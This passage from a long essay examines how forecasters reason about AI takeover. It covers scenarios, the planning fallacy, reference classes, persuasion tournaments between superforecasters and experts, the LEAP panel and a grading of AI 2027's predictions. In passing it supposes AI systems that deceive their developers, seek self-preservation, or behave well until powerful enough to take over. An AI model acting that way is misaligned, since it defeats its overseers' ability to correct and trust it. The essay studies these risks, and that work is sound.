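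If a forecaster thinks software could never gain power over people because it has no body, a story in which an AI system pays people to act for it only has to be possible, not likely, to rebut this. Writing a scenario can also expose a gap in an argument. An author who tries to explain how a system goes from deceiving its developers to controlling an army may find no explanation, and should then be less confident in the argument.

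A scenario can also reveal a route to takeover that a model left out. For example, workshop participants objected that Carlsmith's model left out quiet takeovers. Their scenarios were evidence that one of the model's premises was too narrow, regardless of how likely each scenario was.

### Plans and past projects

People also rely on scenarios when they plan their own work, and researchers can compare those scenarios with what happened. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky named the resulting error the planning fallacy, in which people expect a project to go roughly as they imagine it, even when they know that similar projects have usually taken longer. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. Their predictions averaged about 34 days, and their estimates assuming everything went as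 badly as possible averaged about 49 days. The students actually took about 56 days on average, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

In another of their studies, people thinking aloud about a task mostly described how they would carry it out and rarely mentioned earlier tasks. When the researchers asked people to recall past projects and connect them to the current one, the predictions were no longer too optimistic on average.

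Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo used this kind of evidence to argue for the outside view in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). Kahneman had once worked on a school curriculum in Israel with a team that expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. He asked a colleague who knew the field how long comparable teams had taken. The colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years, though he had ignored this in his own estimate a moment earlier. The team took eight years. Kahneman and Lovallo concluded that a forecaster who applies the inside and outside views with equal skill will usually get a more realistic answer from the outside view.

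The planning fallacy is a reason to doubt smooth stories about both AI takeover and its prevention. A takeover scenario is a plan that AI systems would carry out, so a sceptic can argue that its author may overlook the many ways it can fail. Tversky and Kahneman had made a similar point about scenarios in general. A sequence of likely steps is easy to imagine, while a careful plan can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely. But AI companies' efforts to keep their systems under control are plans too, and a story in which testing catches each dangerous tendency in time may be just as optimistic as a student's thesis schedule. The planning fallacy doesn't show which side's stories are more exaggerated.

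### Which past cases resemble AI?

To use the outside view, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases she treats as similar. For Kahneman's colleague, other curriculum teams were the obvious choice. Someone forecasting AI takeover has several classes to choose from, and the choice can determine the forecast.

Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the choice of reference class matters. If something has happened in none of n past cases, the rule gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2) in the next one. Comparing advanced AI with ten technologies that transformed the economy, none of which took power from humanity, gives 1/12, or about 8%. Comparing it with 1,000 inventions of every kind gives about 0.1%. If we compare it with the arrival of a more capable species, the example of humans and other animals suggests a much higher figure. AI resembles each of these in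 some respects, and counting cases can't show which respect matters most.

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky ran into this problem in their 2008 debate. Hanson compared advanced AI with earlier accelerations in economic growth, such as those brought by farming and industry. He expected the next acceleration to be fast as well, but thought it unlikely that one small project would leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought that what had limited the speed of those accelerations wouldn't limit an AI able to improve its own design, and he saw a closer parallel in the evolution of human intelligence. Both needed object-level arguments about how AI works to defend their comparisons, so the outside view was not a substitute for such arguments.

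In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, observed that people had come to use "outside view" for several different methods, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds strange. The evidence for the outside view mostly concerns reference classes like Kahneman's, and Kokotajlo thought people were wrongly citing it to support the other methods. He recommended that people name the method they are using.

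His advice makes disagreements easier to examine. A critic can check little in "the outside view says takeover is unlikely", but can answer "none of these ten technologies took power from people" by pointing out that none of them could make plans. Some comparisons are still better than others, despite the ambiguity. A forecaster can use several reference classes, see how widely the answers range, and give more weight to the classes whose members have the features she thinks would cause a takeover.

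### Who writes the arguments

A forecaster who ignores vivid details and weighs only the arguments may still have seen an unrepresentative set of arguments. Nuño Sempere, a professional forecaster, raised this problem in a sceptical 2023 essay on existential risk from AI. People who find the case for catastrophe convincing are more likely to spend years developing it than people who find it weak, who usually work on something else. The case for catastrophe can therefore become more detailed and polished than the case against, even if the evidence is balanced. Sempere also distrusted long chains of reasoning that use imprecise concepts.

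In 2007, Yudkowsky illustrated the general problem with a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer mentions every sign that the diamond is inside and omits every sign that it isn't. The signs he mentions may all be real, but a buyer who treats them as a random sample of the evidence will pay too much. To interpret them, the buyer has to consider what the arguer would have left out.

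An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose ten independent considerations bear on takeover. Six double the odds and four halve them, for a combined Bayes factor of 4, so a forecaster who starts at 10% should end at 31%. If she reads only the six in favour and doesn't know the others exist, she will use a factor of 64 and end at 88%. But suppose she knows that there are ten, that each either doubles or halves the odds, and that the writer reports every one that supports his side. She can then infer that the other four halve the odds and reach 31% without reading them.

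Nobody knows how many considerations exist, and many arguments for takeover are versions of the same one. A forecaster can still look for signs that arguments have been filtered to favour one side, such as whether a writer ever mentions evidence against his own view. She can also look for arguments from people who have a reason to supply what others leave out. The Future Fund offered prizes for moving its estimate in either direction, and Grace's list of counterarguments came from an organisation that studies the risks of AI. AI companies may filter in the other direction, since they have commercial reasons to publicise evidence that their products are safe.

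The selection problem affects the number and polish of arguments more than the content of any one of them. If a forecaster can check for herself that a training method sometimes produces unintended goals, it doesn't matter that the person who told her about it was already worried. She still has to remember that someone chose to show her that result over others, especially when she estimates how common such failures are.

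### Moving for a reason

A scenario can change how likely a reader thinks takeover is by making it easier to picture or by giving her a reason she hadn't considered, and the two can feel the same while she is reading. To separate them, she can remove the names, dates and dialogue and write down the general claims that remain. "On a Tuesday in March, the engineers notice that the system has lied to them" might become "developers will detect deception only after they depend on the system". She can then ask whether she had already accounted for that claim, and how much more likely takeover would be if it were true.

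Suppose she gave takeover a 10% chance, considering only open conflict between AI systems and governments. She then reads a story about a gradual loss of control through the economy and realises she had left this route out. If she thinks this route has a 3% chance of leading to takeover in futures where open conflict does not, her estimate should rise to about 12.7%. But if her 10% already included a realistic allowance for routes she hadn't thought of, much of that increase would be double counting. A second story about the same route should not change her estimate, even if it has better characters and a more frightening ending.

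## Do forecasters change their estimates when they are given the arguments?

Researchers have found little movement in either direction among forecasters and experts who spent weeks or months on the question of AI takeover. People who study the arguments for takeover closely should move towards those who already accept them if the arguments are strong evidence, while those who accept them should become less worried after hearing good objections if the arguments are weak.

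### A tournament that paid for persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, usually from universities, research labs or think tanks. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the participants debated 59 questions about long-run risks and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

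Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them online, superforecasters with other superforecasters and experts with other experts. In the later stages, the organisers mixed the two groups and let teams read other teams' written reasons.

Forecasters can't collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had warned that feedback on accuracy comes too slowly for ordinary forecasting contests to suit the subject. The tournament's organisers therefore mostly rewarded other things, as Scott Alexander describes in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). Participants could earn money for arguments that persuaded others, for correctly forecasting smaller events such as a limited nuclear exchange, and for correctly guessing other people's answers. The last method, reciprocal scoring, gives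 people a reason to work on questions that won't resolve for decades, but it rewards knowing what the group thinks. A participant who had become convinced that the risk was 10%, but expected everyone else to say 0.4%, would earn more on such a question by guessing 0.4%.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38% (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). A Bayes factor of about 8 would have raised the median superforecaster's estimate to the median expert's. But neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025).

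Some participants doubted that the arguments had been tested fairly. Peter McCluskey, whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote, had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could think recent AI advances were hype, and he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed. He also did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird found that his team wrote fewer comments over the months. Alexander suspected that many people in the tournament had barely encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months, split with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them.

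### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The institute designed its next study partly to answer these complaints. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. The 11 sceptics had all given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament, and nine were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The researchers recruited the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through a wider search.

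Before the discussions, the researchers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Most of the sceptics later attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions they disagreed on. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

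All 22 forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
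|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest answer | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest answer | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but the discussions explain little of this. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, cited the political response to AI, since GPT-4 had just come out and regulators and the public were starting to react. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, which is the kind of reason the study was meant to produce. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another only corrected a typing error. Their mean fell while their median rose, so the group did not clearly move in either direction.

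One of the more concerned participants lowered their forecast of existential catastrophe after shifting some of that probability to takeover. The study's definition of existential catastrophe excludes futures in which AI systems rule over a large surviving population, so a forecaster can lower this forecast without becoming less worried about takeover.

### Did they understand each other?

At the end of the project, the researchers asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups described the sceptical case in much the same way, writing that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. They also largely agreed on the case for concern, including the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that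 misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for the disagreement, though they accepted that deeper understanding might take longer than eight weeks.

The first item the researchers listed in the concerned group's own case was that survival, too, requires many things to go right. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' lists left this out. The idea is the basis of Soares's model, and it determines how a person combines the other arguments. Someone who accepts every point about progress and goals will still get a low estimate if she multiplies their probabilities as steps towards disaster. The sceptics may therefore have understood each argument without seeing why the other group combined them so differently.

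### Agreement about the next thousand years

Despite their different main forecasts, the two groups nearly agreed on how likely AI is to become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Their disagreement therefore probably didn't come from Carlsmith's first premise, that it becomes possible and affordable to build very capable systems.

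They also gave similar total probabilities to a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including human extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe drop in well-being, whether caused by AI systems' own behaviour or by people misusing them.

| When at least one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
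| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly. The table suggests that much of the disagreement is about timing. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. Three of the sceptics said it would never happen. Sceptics thought that many tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely.

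The agreement is weaker evidence about takeover than it looks, because the bad outcomes included people misusing AI. For extinction that an AI causes intentionally by 2100, the sceptics' median forecast was 0.02% and the other group's was 12%. Still, one sceptic thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

### Trust in arguments with many steps

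Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned participants trusted theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did, and were more willing to rely on reasoning with several steps. The concerned participants thought AI would change the world too much for past frequencies to be a good guide. The sceptics doubted that multi-step reasoning helps predict the future, and one said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory has a firm basis in something like mathematics.

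Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to say that AI will wipe out humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned participants thought it extraordinary to expect humans to survive alongside something more intelligent.

Another commenter on the institute's summary questioned whether this was a general difference in worldview. If the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments about AI but not about economics or war, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Trusting such arguments on every subject would at least be consistent, whether or not it is a good way of thinking. The study covered only AI, so it can't settle this, and the researchers listed the question for future work.

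Each group also expected to learn more if people like themselves changed their minds than if people like their opponents did. The researchers thought this was probably not simple conformity, because if people whose reasoning you respect have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen evidence that would convince you too.

### First exposure to the arguments

Most people in these studies had already encountered the case for concern and had time to adjust to it, so newcomers might react more strongly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) tests this with the Harvard audience whose high initial estimates are described above. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions at the end.

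Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 29 gave a higher probability of extinction or severe disempowerment afterwards, six gave a lower one, and 54 didn't change their answer. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table excludes one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
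|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who already know an argument shouldn't change their estimates when they hear it again, so this is roughly the pattern we would expect if the audience was responding to the arguments. Even the newcomers' change from 50% to 62% corresponds to modest evidence, a Bayes factor of about 1.6.

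But the answers people gave before the event don't fit this explanation as well. If hearing the arguments raised people's estimates permanently, those who had already heard a lot about them should have started with higher estimates than newcomers. The study found no significant relationship between earlier exposure and initial estimates. The effect of a talk may wear off, or people who read more may also find more counterarguments. Newcomers who chose to attend an event with this title may also have been unusually worried already.

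Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and people who had just heard him may have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The study had no comparison group that attended a different talk. The newcomers also became much more confident in their answers, which is a little worrying after an hour on an unfamiliar subject.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly gave each of them one of four short readings. Three were warnings, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, used for comparison, was a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic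 risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance, and the emotional account had much the same effect as the *Wired* article. This is only mild evidence against the fear that gripping scenarios easily sway experts, because just 87 people completed the reading, about 22 for each text, and a passage that takes less than five minutes to read can't contain much of the argument for expecting a takeover.

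Field also found that 63% of the experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and self-preservation. Experts who knew the term better were less likely to consider catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. His experiment, which gave some experts the arguments and checked whether their views changed, supports his suggestion less than the correlation does.

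Open Philanthropy gave six prizes in its 2023 essay contest, including one to *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. The judges said that they didn't endorse every argument in the winning essays, and that they liked some entries for arguing clearly for a conclusion they rejected. A prize therefore shows that the judges found an essay useful, but they may not have changed their estimates after reading it.

### Does exchanging reasons improve accuracy?

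In a 1996 Delphi study by Gene Rowe and George Wright, some participants saw only a summary of the group's answers between rounds, while others also saw people's reasons. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their changes tended to make the forecasts more accurate. This may be because people can check a reason, whereas a group's average can pull them towards it even when it is wrong. So forecasters who update only slightly after weeks of argument may still have improved their forecasts.

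Brief discussion can also help. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), asked more than 5,000 people in a live audience general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The audience then discussed the answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual answers people had given beforehand.

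*Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022) reviews research on group forecasting and notes that Tetlock's experiments support methods built around debate, but that groups can fall into groupthink unless members keep their forecasts independent. Navajas and colleagues reduced this risk by using many small groups that didn't talk to each other. People who discuss AI risk mostly share a few websites and conferences, so their errors are more likely to spread.

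All these results come from questions whose answers researchers could check. In a debate about the height of the Eiffel Tower, someone may remember the answer or know how to estimate it, and the others can recognise that this is better than a guess. This may not happen in a debate about AI takeover. The persuasion tournament can't show whether discussion made its long-run forecasts better or worse, although the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

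### Why did so few people move?

One possible explanation is that the sceptics started from very low probabilities. A forecaster at 0.1% who meets an argument with a Bayes factor of 10 should go to only about 1%, which looks like a tiny change next to the other group's 25%. She also can't consistently expect to be persuaded because, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out, she can't give more than a 10% chance to ending up above 1%.

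This explains why the sceptics stayed far below the concerned group, but not why they hardly changed their estimates. Going from 0.10% to 0.12% takes a factor of only 1.2, so they treated what they heard in those eight weeks as almost no evidence.

They may have been right to do so if they had heard it before. All 11 had taken part in the tournament, so their 0.1% presumably already reflected the arguments they heard there. The same applies to the concerned participants, most of whom must have known the usual objections. The Harvard results fit this explanation too, since the people who knew the arguments best moved least. It doesn't explain why the same arguments had led the two groups to such different estimates.

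If the case for takeover is weak, mainly the concerned group should have moved, becoming less worried as they learned its flaws. They did become less worried, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. If the case is strong and the sceptics had merely failed to understand it, their estimates should have risen. A difference in how much people trust theoretical arguments fits the results better, since neither side's arguments moved the other much. A sceptic who distrusts theoretical arguments about the future, as Alexander came to distrust arguments about ancient history, will barely move however well she understands them.

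Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation for the lack of movement. Participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, rather than weighing the evidence as probability theory recommends, especially on questions about a future so distant that they did not risk being embarrassed by a wrong answer. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk would be.

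The second finding suggests that they misjudged how widely others shared their view. The first is more ambiguous. Most arguments for takeover concern systems much more capable than those of 2022, and according to some, a dangerous system would behave well until it was powerful enough to stop doing so. Someone who believes this should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for later. The lack of feedback also affects superforecasters as much as experts.

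### Does failing to persuade forecasters count against an argument?

In a comment on the study, one reader defended the concerned group's long arguments. Neither AI nor any other technology has ever caused anything like an existential catastrophe, so a sceptic can point to the record. Someone who expects a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, which takes more steps. The difference between the groups might therefore reflect the positions they were defending rather than a taste for theory.

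A second commenter accepted this explanation but didn't think it helped the concerned group. The commenter argued that long, complex arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for their length, and that a person who wants true beliefs gets no credit for defending a difficult position well. The commenter saw such an argument's failure to persuade smart people with a good forecasting record as an extremely strong sign that it isn't good enough, and would have felt quite differently if the superforecasters had all raised their estimates to 1% or 2%. The commenter also thought AI safety researchers had more reason to be biased, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by admitting a mistake.

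The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a sound argument would have been to change the forecasters' estimates. Suppose someone thinks an argument has a 50% chance of being sound. If a sound argument would change the estimates of a panel of accurate forecasters half the time, and an unsound one 10% of the time, then seeing no change should lower her confidence in the argument to about 36%, a drop worth taking seriously but far from a refutation.

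The 2023 sceptics are a less informative panel than this. The researchers chose them because they had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in a tournament that discussed it extensively, which excluded anyone whose estimate the arguments had already raised much higher. In such a group, a sound argument might change estimates only 15% of the time and an unsound one 5%. The sceptics' failure to move would then lower her confidence that the argument is sound only from 50% to 47%. The 2022 tournament provides better evidence for the commenter's claim, because its superforecasters also barely moved and the organisers had chosen them for their accuracy, not their views on AI. However, their record comes mostly from short-term questions and may not show how well they judge theoretical arguments about AI.

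A sceptic who starts at 0.1% because nothing like a takeover has ever happened has already counted the historical record. If she then gives a long argument for takeover less weight merely because its conclusion is unprecedented, she counts that record twice. She can still reject the argument because one of its steps is weak, but she has to say which one.

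## Which approach has predicted AI better so far?

The organisers of the 2022 tournament also asked about events in the next few years, such as AI test scores and the price of clean hydrogen. Thirty-eight of those questions had resolved by mid-2025, and superforecasters did about as well on them as experts did in their own fields. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

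Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
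| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In each row, the experts assigned the outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would give a Bayes factor of about 65 in favour of trusting the experts on AI benchmarks. But all four outcomes happened largely because language models improved faster than either group expected, so the real factor is probably closer to the ratio in a single row.

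The experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts may simply expect fast progress in their own field, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

The results support combining forecasts. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But even the median didn't beat an algorithm that extrapolated the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

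### The expert panel's forecasts

Since summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company leaders.

AI systems have already overtaken some of these forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader replied that the test had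 only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 raised the number that AI could solve by two.

Something similar happened with the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An 80% time horizon of two hours means that a model succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when a new LEAP survey opened in April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

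Experts and superforecasters both raised their forecasts of AI's impact between 2025 and 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 people who were asked in both years to rate AI's expected impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. For example, they expect AI to complete tasks that take people eight hours with 80% reliability in 2028, while the experts expect this in 2030.

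Both groups still expect AGI to be a little over 20 years away. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people have tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years in the future whenever they were asked, so these dates may partly reflect habit.

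In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. In this period, outsiders who heavily discounted the leaders' predictions because of their commercial motives made their own forecasts less accurate.

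Surveys have not always underestimated AI progress. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 88% by the end of the year, and the best model got 81%. They also overestimated progress on other benchmarks, but the combined revenue of the leading AI companies was about twice what they expected. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks.

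### Bad luck or a bad method?

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called AI a "forecasting anomaly". One underestimate he listed was from summer 2026, when top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. These problems are among the most famous open problems in mathematics.

He described two possible explanations. The misses may reflect a single mistake, since anyone who underestimated the general speed of progress between 2022 and 2026 would be wrong on many questions at once. Or the outside view, where good forecasters usually start, may work badly for AI. Reasoning from one big idea, as Tetlock's hedgehogs did, may work better if the idea is right. One such idea is that AI systems improve predictably as companies train them with more computing power.

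Repeated misses should gradually make the second explanation more plausible. The tournament's participants could hardly have known in 2022 that language models would improve so quickly, but LEAP's experts had seen three more years of progress and still underestimated results on LiveCodeBench Pro. However, the overestimates for 2025 show that people who think a lot about AI can also expect too much.

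AI systems that make forecasts don't settle which approach predicts AI better, even though they have become very accurate on other subjects. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that these systems had probably matched skilled humans on its benchmark. But they have also underestimated AI progress. Researchers at the institute told Alexander that when such a system is asked to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress, it just raises all its AI estimates without working out what those views imply.

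### Two scenarios

In 2021, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario for the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as almost entirely right, but Scott Alexander wrote that post just after co-writing *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

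*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is more detailed. In its story, AI automates programming by early 2027 and then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives within the year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

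In early 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario for each numerical prediction, and puts real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The real score reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

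That figure comes from averaging within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple average of all 15 would have been 75%, and the median was 84%. The method used gives the lowest of the three figures, but a reader who cares most about computing power could defend the higher ones.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They put real progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace and used 75% for their own forecasts. They had also changed the list of predictions. Dropping the old benchmark predictions removed one of the worst misses, while dropping some predictions about computing power removed a category that had mostly been on pace. The increase from 65% to about 75% therefore doesn't show how much AI progress sped up.

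The scenario's biggest numerical miss was public interest in AI, which it predicted would rise. The survey its authors used showed no increase, though they suspected they had picked a poor measure. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects in mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of this. It put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in early 2026 the authors thought the real lead was at most two months.

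An outside grader with a fixed list of predictions might have reached a different figure. A reader of the newsletter Second Thoughts took the authors' 80% score for revenue to mean revenue was behind schedule. One author replied that the score averaged revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, with valuations, which were behind. The score for how much AI speeds up AI research was very low because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began, so progress since then looked slow compared with the original prediction.

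### The model behind the story

The scenario's timeline was based partly on a model that extrapolated METR's time horizons until AI could do the work of the best programmers. How soon this happens depends heavily on whether each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the horizon is one hour today and doubles every six months. Reaching 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, takes 11 doublings, or 5.5 years. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, it takes about 3.4 years. With this acceleration, the horizon would become infinite after five years, so even a far harder target wouldn't delay the date much.

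The forecasters acknowledge that people disagree strongly about this acceleration and that nobody knows which horizon, if any, would be enough. They now also extrapolate from company revenue and from how much AI speeds up programming. The graph they originally shared contained an error. By early 2026, real horizons had grown at 66% of the pace shown by its curve, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model that matched the scenario.

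Even people involved in the project disagreed about the dates. The company FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timeline forecast, expected AI to take about three times as long to surpass the best programmers as the others expected. Lifland's median was 2030, while the model's was December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. He had judged that the model left out something he couldn't name, and that judgement was apparently more reliable than the model's result.

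*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), by an outside critic who thought the scenario was far off, predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would not be meaningfully improving itself and nothing particularly scary would have happened. The deadline hasn't passed, and people may disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was scary enough to count.

Arguments have also produced dates that look much too late. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast when AGI would arrive by estimating how much computing power it might need and how quickly developers could obtain it. Her result centred on the 2050s. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander argued that most of her assumptions had held up but that her date no longer seemed plausible. The biggest problem was her assumption that better algorithms would make computing power about 30% more effective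 each year, while he put the actual figure at 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies effectiveness by about 4 and the second by about 240. But the LEAP experts' median for AGI is still 2050, so many experts don't share the view of the future behind Alexander's verdict on Cotra's date.

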